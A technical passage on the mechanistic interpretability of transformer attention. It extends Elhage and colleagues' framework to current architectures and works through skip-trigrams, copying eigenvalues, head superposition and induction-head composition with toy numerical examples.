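For the recorded text, the second run gives exactly the same logits as the first. To see what happens when the input changes, we can leave out the invented neuron and double the embedding of "cat" from (0, 2) to (0, 4). With frozen patterns, the contribution of "cat" to the logit for "down" also doubles, and that logit rises from 1.72 to 3.26. If the head recomputes its pattern, its attention to "cat" also rises from 0.77 to 0.98, and the logit rises to 3.94.

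Freezing the attention patterns therefore explains the prediction given where the heads attended, but explaining why they attended there requires analysing the QK circuits. The method also can't linearise an MLP layer, because the layer's function stays nonlinear even when the attention patterns are fixed.

### The scale factor left by normalisation

The models that Elhage and colleagues studied apply layer normalisation each time a layer reads the stream. The normalisation subtracts the vector's average from each coordinate, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. All of these steps except the division are the same for every input, so the next layer's weights and biases can absorb them. For example, if the learned weights are (2, 0.5) and the next neuron's input weights are (1, −1), multiplying them coordinate by coordinate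 gives input weights of (2, −0.5), which replace both sets.

The division remains because the standard deviation depends on the text. But everything a layer reads at a given position is divided by the same number, so components' direct contributions to the logits at that position can still be compared.

Paths through different layers are harder to compare, because the weights alone don't determine which path matters more. Suppose the weights along two paths both multiply to 6. The first path goes straight to the logits through the final normalisation, where the standard deviation is 3, so it contributes 2. The second path first goes through a head whose normalisation divides by 0.5, so it contributes 6 / 0.5 / 3 = 4. In another text, the head's normalisation might divide by 2, and the second path would contribute only 1.

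Removing a component also changes the standard deviation, which rescales everything that remains. Elhage and colleagues suggested training models with batch normalisation instead, because it uses fixed averages after training and so could be merged entirely into the neighbouring weights.

### Position and normalisation in current models

Few recent models use the attention layer described above without changes. Raschka's table *attention mechanism distribution*, based on a gallery of language-model designs, lists only three that mainly use classic multi-head attention: GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.

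One common change is rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. When the model takes their dot product, only the difference between the rotations remains, so the score becomes

x_tᵀ W_Qᵀ R_{s−t} W_K x_s

where R_{s−t} is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. The head now has a different QK matrix for every offset. In the invented model, the query of "sat" and the key of "cat" are both (0, 2), which gives a score of 4. With a rotation of 60 degrees per position, the score would fall to 2 if "cat" were one position back and to −2 if it were two positions back.

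With rotary encoding, the QK circuit is therefore a family of matrices. Researchers can still calculate them all from the same W_Q and W_K and a known rotation, but one table of token pairs no longer describes the head. Elhage and colleagues anticipated this difficulty and avoided rotary encoding in their own models, instead adding position patterns to the inputs of W_Q and W_K.

The Chinese company DeepSeek applies rotary encoding to only part of each vector. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the rotation covers the last 64 coordinates in the company's V4 models. Google's *Gemma 4 31B* describes using a variant called proportional RoPE in the layers that attend to the whole text. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has no rotary encoding.

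Many current models also replace layer normalisation with RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without subtracting their average. This leaves less to fold into nearby weights, but the same kind of scale factor remains. DeepSeek's engineers use this algebra to save time in one part of V4.1-Flash. They fold the normalisation weights into the next matrix in advance and divide by the root mean square after the multiplication (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026).

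Some models also normalise the queries and keys. In the invented model, this would change the raw scores for "the", "cat" and "sat" from 2, 4 and 0 to 1.41, 2 and 0. The score for "cat" falls by a larger fraction than the score for "the" because "cat" has a longer key. W_QK still determines the direction of each comparison, but each score is also multiplied by one factor for its query and one for its key. DeepSeek-V4 does this, and so does Gemma 4 (Raschka, *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*).

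Gemma 4 also applies RMSNorm to each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. Its scale factor depends on the combined output of all the heads in the layer. For a given value of that factor, the heads' contributions still add up, but removing one head changes the factor and so rescales the others.

### Shared keys and values

Keeping keys and values for every earlier token takes a lot of memory. Grouped-query attention reduces this by giving several heads the same W_K and W_V. Each head keeps its own W_Q and its own block of W_O, so its combined matrices are

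W_QK^h = (W_Q^h)ᵀ W_K^group and W_OV^h = W_O^h W_V^group

The equations still hold when groups of heads share keys and values, but heads in the same group must read the same information from each source position. They can differ only in which positions they attend to and how they write the result. In Gemma 4 31B, each layer that attends to nearby text has 16 sets of keys and values, and each layer that attends to the whole text has four.

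Those whole-text layers also use the keys as values, so W_K takes the place of W_V and appears in both W_QK and W_OV. The invented model's keys and values are also equal, and its two circuits can still be written separately. But a researcher who edits W_K to change what a head moves will also change where it attends.

Multi-head latent attention compresses each stream vector into a short vector that all the heads share, W_D x, and computes every head's keys and values from it. If W_UK^h and W_UV^h are the matrices that expand it for head h, then

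W_QK^h = (W_Q^h)ᵀ W_UK^h W_D and W_OV^h = W_O^h W_UV^h W_D

This adds a factor to each product, and any normalisation of the short vector adds a scale. Kimi K3 uses latent attention in 24 of its 93 layers. These layers have no rotary encoding, so each head again has a single QK matrix. They also multiply the heads' results by gates, which are numbers computed from the current position. To keep the output linear, researchers would have to freeze the gates as well as the attention patterns.

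DeepSeek-V4 goes further and merges the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, with separate weights for each coordinate. Suppose two tokens have entries (4, 6) and (2, 10). If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for the first coordinate and 0.2 and 0.8 for the second, the merged entry is (3.8, 9.2). The first token has most of the weight in the first coordinate but little in the second, so no single number measures how much a head attends to that token. The form A ⊗ W_OV still holds between merged entries and outputs, but not between individual tokens and outputs. If researchers freeze the merging weights, the attention patterns and the normalisation scales, the output is still linear in the stream.

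Each merged entry in DeepSeek-V4 serves as both key and value, so the values carry the rotation meant for the keys. DeepSeek rotates the head's output back by the current position, which leaves a rotation that depends on distance. The OV circuit therefore also has a different matrix for each distance. DeepSeek also adds a learned term to the denominator of softmax, which is harmless to the equations and lets a head's attention weights add up to almost zero. A head can then collect almost nothing without attending to a separator, as Kobayashi and colleagues wanted.

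V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, and the upper 20 compute their long-range keys and values from the residual stream as it was after layer 20. Layer 25 therefore can't affect the long-range keys or values that layer 30 uses, although it can still affect layer 30's queries and its attention to nearby tokens. Many terms in a standard transformer's expansion are missing as a result, which simplifies this part of the algebra.

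### Linear attention

The remaining 69 layers of Kimi K3 use Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA, a form of linear attention. These layers don't keep separate keys and values for each token. They store the past in a matrix of fixed size, much as a recurrent network does. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the update, which in the notation used here is

S_t = S_{t−1} D_t + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1} D_t k_t) k_tᵀ

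S is the stored matrix. D_t makes parts of it fade, and β_t controls how strongly the layer writes. The bracket is the difference between the new value and the value already stored under that key. To read from memory, the layer multiplies S_t by a query q_t.

In an example with no fading, β = 1 and values that are single numbers, the first token stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0). The second token has the same key and the value 3, so the layer replaces 5 with 3. The query (1, 0) then retrieves 3, and the first token contributes nothing. If the second token's key is (0, 1) instead, the layer keeps the 5, and the same query retrieves it. The first token's contribution therefore depends on the key of a later token.

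In standard attention, the score between two positions depends only on their own vectors. KDA has no such score, so A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x) does not survive. But substituting the update into itself repeatedly shows that the output is still a weighted sum of values, Σ_s A_{t,s} v_s, with

A_{t,s} = β_s k_sᵀ M_{s+1} … M_t q_t, where M_r = D_r (Id − β_r k_r k_rᵀ)

These weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. Once they are frozen, the output is linear in the values, so the OV half of the framework still applies from the values onward. The earlier steps are more complicated, because the layer diagram in Kimi (2026) includes short convolutions that mix neighbouring tokens before the layer stores anything. Any nonlinear function applied at that stage would also have to be frozen.

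KDA has spread quickly. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three KDA layers for each layer of full attention, and notes that Qwen3-Next uses a related method called Gated DeltaNet. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* reports that GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 KDA layers and 11 of other kinds. In models like these, the QK equation therefore applies to only about a quarter of the layers. Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, was released in November 2026 and keeps all 69 KDA layers. In the other 24 layers, a learned indexer now chooses up to 2,048 positions for each query to attend to. An attention pattern recorded from those layers would be zero at every other position, and the QK analysis would also have to account for the indexer.

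### Several residual streams

Some recent designs change the residual stream itself. Hyper-connections replace the single stream with n parallel ones, stored as the rows of a table X. Layer l reads a mixture of the streams and writes its result back to all of them:

X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + c_l F_l(a_l X_l)

Here a_l holds the weights for reading from each stream, c_l holds the weights for writing to each stream, and B_l mixes the streams. In DeepSeek-V4, all three depend partly on the current contents of the streams, so they vary from token to token.

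The plain sum is gone, because later mixing matrices keep changing what an earlier layer wrote. But the mixing acts only across streams and not on the coordinates within them. By the time layer m reads the output of layer l, the mixing has multiplied that output by a single number:

a_m B_{m−1} … B_{l+1} c_l

The virtual weights between the two layers are therefore the earlier ones multiplied by this number. Suppose there are two streams and an early layer writes only to the first. One mixing step then replaces each stream with 0.9 of itself plus 0.1 of the other. A later layer that reads only the first stream gets 0.9 of the early layer's output, and one that reads only the second gets 0.1. The virtual weight of −1 between the two neurons earlier in this section would become −0.9 in the first case and −0.1 in the second.

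In the original hyper-connections, nothing limits the product of the mixing matrices. *xHC* (2026) notes that this product can amplify or weaken signals as they pass through the layers. A factor of 1.1 per layer would grow to about 300 after 60 layers. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) attributed severe training instability to this kind of problem and introduced manifold-constrained hyper-connections to prevent it. This method requires that the entries of each B_l not be negative and that every row and column add up to 1.

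The constraint also helps with interpretation because, when the columns add up to 1, mixing moves information between streams without changing their total. The sum of the streams is therefore a running total like the original residual stream, with each layer's output multiplied by its total writing weight. In DeepSeek-V4 the reading and writing weights can't be negative either, so the input text can change the strength of a virtual weight but not its sign.

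DeepSeek's V4 and V4.1-Flash use this design. GLM-5.3-Flash also uses it, with four streams, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a modified version, also with four. Tencent's Hy4, which Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists with the date 20 November 2026, has four streams and uses a variant called identity hyper-connections.

Kimi K3 uses a different method, Attention Residuals, in which each layer reads a combination of earlier outputs weighted by attention scores. Raschka reports that this improves performance slightly but consistently, and adds about 4% overhead to training and 2% to running the model. The virtual weights are again unchanged except for a scaling factor, which is the attention weight that the later layer gives to the earlier output.

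Normalisation already introduced scale factors that depend on the text into the framework, but it applies a single factor to everything a layer reads. These newer designs use a different factor for each pair of layers. Direct logit attribution still works if researchers record the factors during a run, but finding the strongest connections from the weights alone is harder than it was in 2021.

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) argue that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and so don't transfer directly to models with several. They trained a constrained four-stream model with 781 million parameters, recorded its mixing weights during a normal run, and held them fixed, which is similar to freezing attention. They then set two streams to zero at one layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the change in the model's predictions restoring it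 undid.

With streams 0 and 2 removed, restoring stream 0 undid 81% of the change on average and restoring stream 2 undid 75%, so either stream can largely make up for the loss of the other. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% but restoring stream 1 undid only 67%, even though the two held fairly similar representations. The model was weak, passing a check of factual knowledge on only 65 of 21,919 prompts, so larger models may divide the work differently. According to *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), research on how trained models use their streams has only recently begun.

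## The one-layer model: rules linking an earlier token, the current token and the next

Elhage and colleagues first applied their algebra to a model with no layers at all. It embeds the current token and immediately converts the result into logits:

T = W_U W_E

T is a table with one logit for every pair of current and next tokens. No information moves between positions, so after "the cat sat" the model can use only "sat". At best it learns bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows another. Suppose "cat" follows "the" 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and "mat" 10%. The ideal logits are the natural logarithms of these shares, −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, or the same numbers plus any constant. Even then the average loss after "the" is 0.90 nats, because any of the three tokens can come next.

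A real model can't fit every pair of tokens exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, T has 2.5 billion entries, but if d_model is 768, the two matrices multiplied to form it have only about 77 million in total.

The product W_U W_E also appears in larger transformers as the direct path from the current token to the prediction. Other components predict some common pairs too, so Elhage and colleagues expected the direct path to cover the pairs those components miss. They found that it often covers pairs that no general rule of grammar explains, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Because the direct path helps predict the next token, W_U is not the inverse of W_E, despite the name "unembedding". An inverse would make the model predict the current token again.

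### Bigrams in full models

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for bigram predictions inside complete GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. They froze each model's weights and trained a mask that switches individual weights on or off, leaving the embedding, unembedding and normalisation untouched. The training loss measured how far the masked model's predictions were from the true bigram probabilities and added a penalty on the share of weights left on.

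They scored each mask by correlating the masked model's surprisal (its loss on each token) with that of a bigram table. They found masks with correlations above 0.95 in every model, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models. About 10 million weights were enough for the best results, whatever the model's size. In Pythia 1B, 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, reached a correlation of 0.959.

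The largest share of these weights was in the first MLP layer. Chang and Bergen also tested the direct path alone by keeping only the embedding and unembedding. The table gives correlations with bigram surprisal for masks with no penalty on size.

| Model | Full model | Masked model | Embedding and unembedding only | With a learned linear map between them | Masked model, random layers but trained embeddings |
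|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.305 | 0.615 | 0.965 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.936 | 0.986 |
| GPT-2 small (retrained) | 0.680 | 0.987 | 0.680 | 0.921 | 0.974 |

So in these models W_U W_E is not a bigram table. Even the correlation of 0.68 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model based only on token frequency would also correlate with bigram surprisal to some degree. This doesn't contradict the 2021 framework, under which the direct path should hold only a remainder of the bigram statistics. But the zero-layer model is a poor guide to where a full transformer stores those statistics. Much of the bigram computation seems to happen in the first layer, which rotates the residual stream away from the current token and towards the next one. In GPT-2 large, the typical rotation needed to reach the final layer's vectors fell from 70.5 to 46.3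 degrees across that layer.

The last column of the table shows that the researchers could still find a mask that produced bigram predictions after replacing all the weights between the trained embeddings with random ones. Finding such a mask in a trained model is therefore weak evidence of what the model does.

The ablations are better evidence. Removing the bigram weights made the models repeat a single common token, while removing an equally large random set from the same layers had almost no effect. In Pythia 1B, the bigram weights also overlapped 15 times more than chance with the weights that a separate search had picked for reproducing the full model's predictions. These results show that the bigram weights matter for prediction. They don't show that the intact model makes a bigram prediction as a separate step, and Chang and Bergen don't claim that it does.

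### From one attention layer to skip-trigrams

With one attention layer and no MLP layer, the model is a product of three steps:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) (Id ⊗ W_E)

Multiplying this out gives the direct path plus one term for each head, the formula that the previous section reached by freezing the attention patterns. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. For a single possible next token c, the result is

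logit(c) = D(b, c) + Σ_h Σ_s A^h_s × O^h(a_s, c)

Here b is the current token and a_s is the token at position s. D is the direct path's table, and O^h is the table for head h's full OV circuit. A^h_s is head h's attention to position s, based on the scores in its full QK circuit.

Each term in the double sum involves a source token a, the current token b and the next token c. Elhage and colleagues call this triple a skip-trigram and write it a … b → c, where the dots stand for any number of tokens in between. The invented model contains the skip-trigram "cat … sat → down", which adds 0.768 × 2 = 1.54 to the logit for "down" in "the cat sat".

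Two details of the real models simplify the tables. Position patterns enter only through W_Q and W_K, so the OV table doesn't need to include them. Because the attention layer's input otherwise consists only of token embeddings, the researchers could apply its layer normalisation to every embedding in advance, leaving only the final normalisation dependent on the text.

Each table has about 2.5 billion entries, like T, so 12 heads with two tables each have about 60 billion. Together, one head's two tables assign an effect to each of 125 trillion possible skip-trigrams. But like W_QK, each table has a rank of at most 64, so it can be written as the product of two factors with 6.4 million entries in total, about 1/400 as many as the full table.

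### What the rules do

To find interesting rules, the researchers picked a source token, then listed the current tokens with the highest QK scores and the next tokens with the largest OV effects. They chose source tokens they found interesting, but also published uncurated lists of the largest entries.

Most heads use most of their capacity for copying. The OV circuit makes a source token raise its own logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. The QK circuit makes the head attend to a token mainly from positions where that token could plausibly come next. In text with LaTeX formulas, for example, if the source token is "lambda" and the current token is "$\", the head raises the logit of "lambda" as the next token. In web pages, another rule copies "nbsp", the code for a space that prevents a line break, after ">&".

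Copying is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model uses the prompt to improve its predictions without changing its weights. Once a word has appeared in the text, the model becomes more likely to predict it again.

Some copying rules exist only because of how the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, handles spaces. It usually attaches a space to the word after it, so " Ralph" in the middle of a sentence is one token. At the start of a paragraph, the name has no space before it and is split into "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialise in handling such splits. At "R", they attend to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph".

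Other rules store facts. When the source token is "Israel" and the current token is "K", one head promotes "nes", which makes sense only if the reader knows that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. The researchers suggest typing puzzling rules into a search engine and looking at the autocompletions.

A few heads attend mainly by position, including one that favours the current and previous tokens. To see how a head can do this, suppose that position t has the pattern (cos 60t°, sin 60t°). If W_Q turns this pattern back by 60 degrees and W_K leaves it alone, the position part of the score is

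cos(60° × (t − 1 − s))

This is 1 for the previous token, where s = t − 1, and 0.5 for the current token and the token two back. The pattern repeats every six positions, so it is also 1 for the token seven back. A real head therefore needs several patterns with different periods. Such heads still follow rules about three tokens, but the rules apply only when the source is at the right distance, and the table of token pairs doesn't show that condition.

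### The eigenvalue test for copying

Nobody can check billions of entries by eye, so Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number that would show whether a head copies. They used the eigenvalues of its full OV circuit, M = W_U W_OV W_E. An eigenvector v of M is a mixture of tokens for which

M v = λ v

When the head moves this mixture, it changes the logits in the same proportions, multiplied by the eigenvalue λ. If λ is positive, the tokens in the mixture raise their own logits as a group.

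For example, suppose a head moves only grammatical gender. Each of "he", "him", "she" and "her" raises the two words of its own gender by 1 and lowers the other two by 1. The mixture (1, 1, −1, −1) is an eigenvector with λ = 4, since multiplying the table by it gives (4, 4, −4, −4). The other three eigenvalues are zero. This head passes the test, although it treats "he" and "him" identically. The one-layer models had no such heads, but Elhage and colleagues often saw heads in slightly larger models that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. They regard this as copying in a meaningful sense, which is one reason they found "copying" hard to define.

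Computing the eigenvalues of a 50,000 × 50,000 table would be slow. But AB and BA always have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the researchers could move W_U W_O from the front of the product to the back and work with

W_V W_E W_U W_O

which is only 64 × 64. In the invented model, this turns the 4 × 4 OV table into a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (−1.5, 1) and (0.5, 0). Its eigenvalues are 0.28 and −1.78. One way to summarise them is to divide their sum by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 1 if they are all positive and −1 if they are all negative. Here the result is −0.73, so the invented head does not copy. The original table agrees, since the largest effect any token has on its own logit is that "sat" lowers "sat" by 2.

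A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, and the heads' OV circuits looked like this before training. After training, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model had positive enough eigenvalues to count as copying heads. This matched what the researchers saw when they read the largest entries.

Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies, however. This invented head knows only two words:

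| Source token | Effect on "red" | Effect on "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| red | −1 | 3 |
| blue | −2 | 4 |

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive. Yet it promotes "blue" whichever word it attends to, and "red" lowers its own logit. This can happen because the eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (2, −3), point in almost the same direction, so describing a single word requires large amounts of each that nearly cancel. Positive eigenvalues do guarantee copying on average, because the sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the table's diagonal, which contains each token's effect on itself. Here both sums are 3, although one diagonal entry is negative.

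Elhage and colleagues therefore also looked at the diagonal directly, and considered counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These measures gave similar results, but the researchers did not think any of them fully captured copying. For trained heads, agreement between several imperfect measures and a manual reading is fairly convincing evidence of copying, though the eigenvalues alone would not be enough to judge a single unfamiliar head.

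### Why "keep … in mind" also gives "in bay"

For each source token, a head multiplies an attention weight, which depends on the source and current tokens, by an OV effect, which depends on the source and next tokens. Neither factor depends on all three tokens. This causes errors with phrases such as "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", where other words may come between "keep" and the rest of the phrase.

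Suppose one head handles both phrases. It gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.8 from "in" and 0.5 from "at". When it attends fully to "keep", it raises the logit of "mind" by 3 and that of "bay" by 4.

| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| at | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The head has raised "in mind" and "at bay", as it should, but also "in bay" and "at mind". Different numbers would not fix this, because attention weights can't be negative. If "keep" raises "bay" after "at", it can't lower "bay" after "in". The head can avoid raising "in bay" only by giving "keep" no weight after "in", and then it no longer raises "in mind" either. The product of the two correct effects (2.4 × 2.0) must also equal the product of the two wrong ones (3.2 × 1.5), so making both correct effects larger can't leave both errors small.

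Other parts of the model can hide the error. Suppose that after "in", the direct path lowers the logit of "bay" by 4 and leaves that of "mind" unchanged. In a text without "keep", "mind" is then 55 times as likely as "bay". With "keep", the logits are 2.4 for "mind" and −0.8 for "bay", so "mind" is still 25 times as likely. The model would rarely write "in bay", but "keep" has made that mistake more likely relative to "in mind".

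Elhage and colleagues found errors of this kind in many heads and called them bugs. They thought the model probably gains more from the correct phrases than it loses from the errors, but they did not measure how much the errors hurt its predictions. The example shows how reading weights can help. From the outputs alone, it would seem strange that "keep" makes "in bay" more likely, but the form of the head makes this unavoidable.

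### How heads switch rules on and off

The limit applies to a single head. A model with several heads can get around it, most simply by giving "in mind" to one head and "at bay" to another, but there are far more such phrases than heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes small one-layer models trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared unusually often. Like the two "keep" phrases, these skip-trigrams shared a source token but had different current and next tokens. When there were more of them than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. The researchers called this attention head superposition, by analogy with features that share neurons.

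They did not yet know what algorithm the models were using. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* took up the same subject, and a comment on that post calls the May result a cautionary tale about seeing superposition in an algorithm one hasn't yet understood. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gives the solution for a simpler model, in which two heads can represent a large number of these rules with no errors at all. With the "keep" phrases and invented effects of 5, it works like this:

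| Text | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 writes | Head 2 attends to | Head 2 writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | in | mind +5 | keep | nothing | mind +5 |
| in, without "keep" | in | mind +5 | in | mind −5 | 0 |
| keep … at | at | bay +5 | keep | nothing | bay +5 |
| at, without "keep" | at | bay +5 | at | bay −5 | 0 |

Head 1 always behaves as if "keep" had occurred. Head 2 cancels this effect unless "keep" is present and draws its attention away. Neither head makes "in bay" or "at mind" more likely.

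In this solution "keep" has no OV effect in either head, so searching the tables for skip-trigrams starting with "keep" would turn up none. The largest entries would be "in … in → mind" in one head and its exact opposite in the other. A researcher would see the rule about "keep" only by considering both heads' attention and output together. The trained models were less tidy, with the skip-trigrams split between their heads. After working out the algorithm, Anthropic's researchers were no longer certain that the original example should be called superposition.

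The trick works because a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so attention to one token takes attention away from the others. Elhage and colleagues mention only in a footnote that the weights depend on all the source tokens, but this deserves more emphasis because it lets a one-layer model do things that no fixed list of skip-trigrams can.

Suppose a text mentions Ann or Bob and then tea or coffee, and always ends with the same current token. The next token should be "yes" for Ann with tea or Bob with coffee, and "no" for the other two pairs. If each skip-trigram had a fixed strength, the lead of "yes" over "no" would be

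f(person) + g(drink) + k

where k comes from the current token. This must be positive for Ann with tea and for Bob with coffee, so those two leads have a positive sum. It must be negative for Ann with coffee and for Bob with tea, so those two have a negative sum. But both sums equal f(Ann) + f(Bob) + g(tea) + g(coffee) + 2k, which is a contradiction.

Two attention heads can solve the task. If "Bob" is in the text, the first head attends to the name and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the drink, and promotes "yes" for tea and "no" for coffee. The second head does the same with "Ann" in place of "Bob" and the two answers swapped. In each text, one head writes nothing and the other gives the right answer.

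A one-layer model can therefore be described as a collection of bigrams and skip-trigrams only if the strength of each skip-trigram can change with the rest of the text. Once researchers record the attention patterns for a text, the sum is exact. But researchers who try to read fixed strengths from the tables in advance can miss what the model does.

### Is the model "fully understood"?

Elhage and colleagues considered whether this model shows that people can fully understand at least the simplest transformer, and gave a qualified answer. They said they understood it in the way that someone understands a giant linear regression, or a large database and what it means to query it. No algorithmic mystery remains, because every number now refers to particular tokens. But there is "far too much there for one to hold the model in their head", and they compared the result to a giant pile of cards.

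There are good reasons to call this understanding. Anyone with the tables can work out the model's prediction for any text, including text unlike the training data, by looking up entries, applying softmax and adding. The method also explains particular failures, as with "keep". Few explanations of neural networks do either of these things.

One objection is that the original weights already allow exact predictions. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding includes being able to predict a network's behaviour on arbitrary inputs, but they presumably did not mean to count running the network. Rewriting the weights as tables makes each number easier to interpret but the whole description longer, because the tables have many more entries than the model has parameters. The tables' low rank means that a short description exists mathematically, but the 64 dimensions inside a head have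 no obvious meaning of their own.

The entries are also harder to interpret than they look. An effect of zero may only mean that another head attends to the same token and already produces the needed effect. QK scores for different current tokens aren't comparable, because softmax ignores anything added equally to every score. Scores of 2, 4 and 0 give the same attention as 12, 14 and 10, so a score of 12 can be weak in one row while a score of 4 is strong in another. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged both problems and saw no clearly right way to normalise the scores. A third problem is that tokens compete, so an entry's effect depends on which other tokens are present.

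Which tokens occur together depends on the language, not on the weights. A head might attend strongly to programming keywords and write nothing, which would suppress its other rules in code. A researcher who didn't know that those keywords appear mainly in code would have no reason to connect the entries. Spotting errors also takes knowledge of English, since the tables don't show that "in mind" is correct and "in bay" is a bug. However, an explanation that relies on typical text may fail on unusual text, where unexpected behaviour is most worrying. A complete set of tables at least covers those cases, even if nobody has looked them up.

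The comparison with a database seems about right to us. We know how the model produces an answer, but we don't know most of what it has stored, and the July 2023 result shows that even a search for one specific rule can fail. Whether we fully understand the model depends mainly on whether understanding requires a summary a person could use. Nobody had produced one for this model in 2021, although Elhage and colleagues were optimistic that the right way of splitting up the matrices would help. A 2026 study addresses a similar question about a one-layer model that also has an MLP layer.

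Part of the difficulty may be that a head is the wrong unit of analysis. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for one attention layer of an 18-layer model. The substitute had 100,000 features, each of which moved one piece of information using its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. This is moderate evidence that the larger model spreads many of its rules over several heads, as the toy models did.

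Jermyn and colleagues also expected skip-trigrams and copying to form two separate groups. A skip-trigram needs to move only one dimension of information, enough to record that "keep" occurred, whereas copying arbitrary words needs many. But when they grouped features that used the same mixture of heads, the group sizes varied smoothly from small to large. They repeated the analysis with a second method that covered two layers and got a similar result. The neat division between rules about particular words and general copying may therefore not exist in larger models.

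Their substitute takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it can show what a feature moves and between which positions, but not why the heads attend there. Jermyn and colleagues call this the main remaining problem. In a one-layer model, the QK table gives the score for every pair of tokens. The heads in a second layer compare vectors that the first layer has already changed, so a table of token pairs is not enough to give their scores.

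## The two-layer model: how heads combine to continue repeated text

A head in the second attention layer takes its input from a residual stream that the first layer has already changed, so an earlier head's output can affect its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues called these three effects Q-, K- and V-composition. Without composition, a second layer would only give the model more heads for skip-trigrams.

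### What each kind of composition adds

Let a stand for a head in the first layer and b for a head in the second. The two-layer model is then

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) (Id + Σ_b A^b ⊗ W_OV^b) (Id + Σ_a A^a ⊗ W_OV^a) (Id ⊗ W_E)

Multiplying this out gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_a A^a ⊗ W_U W_OV^a W_E + Σ_b A^b ⊗ W_U W_OV^b W_E + Σ_{a,b} A^b A^a ⊗ W_U W_OV^b W_OV^a W_E

The direct path and the single-head terms have the same form as in the one-layer model. The terms that contain both a and b come from V-composition. With 12 heads in each layer, the model has one direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 terms for pairs of heads.

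Q- and K-composition are hidden inside the attention pattern A^b. To bring them out, write the stream at position t as e_t + m_t, where e_t is the token's embedding and m_t is what head a wrote there. The score that head b gives to position s from position t is

(e_t + m_t)ᵀ W_QK (e_s + m_s) = e_tᵀ W_QK e_s + m_tᵀ W_QK e_s + e_tᵀ W_QK m_s + m_tᵀ W_QK m_s

The term with e_t and e_s is the familiar table of token pairs. The term with m_t and e_s is Q-composition, the one with e_t and m_s is K-composition, and the one with m_t and m_s combines the two. The table gives each kind of composition in the notation of the 2021 framework, without W_E and W_U. In the terms for scores, the first factor moves information on the query side, the second moves it on the key side, and the third compares the results.

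| Composition | What the earlier head changes | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Q | where the later head attends, through its queries | A^a ⊗ Id ⊗ (W_OV^a)ᵀ W_QK^b, in the scores |
| K | where the later head attends, through its keys | Id ⊗ A^a ⊗ W_QK^b W_OV^a, in the scores |
| V | what information the later head moves | A^b A^a ⊗ W_OV^b W_OV^a, in the logits |

V-composition moves information twice in a row, which is equivalent to moving it once. The pair of heads therefore acts like one extra head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. Q- and K-composition can't be reduced this way because the earlier head's output affects the later head through a softmax.

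### Continuing "D urs ley"

In small two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that composition seemed to serve mainly to create what they called induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. One of their test texts was the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, where the name "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". After the name has appeared once, an induction head at the next "D" predicts "urs".

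An invented model with eight coordinates in its stream shows how this works. At each position, the first four coordinates record the token ("D", "urs", "ley" or "said"), and the last four start at zero. The text is a start marker, whose vector is all zeros, followed by "D urs ley said D".

A head in the first layer always attends to the previous token and copies that token's first four coordinates into the current position's last four. The stream at "urs" now records both "urs" and the token before it, "D". A head in the second layer takes its query from the first four coordinates and its keys from the last four. It gives a score of 4 to any position whose previous token is the same as the current token, and 0 to every other position.

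| Token | Previous token, as copied by the first head | Score from the final "D" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | nothing | 0 | 0.017 |
| D | nothing | 0 | 0.017 |
| urs | D | 4 | 0.916 |
| ley | urs | 0 | 0.017 |
| said | ley | 0 | 0.017 |
| D (final) | said | 0 | 0.017 |

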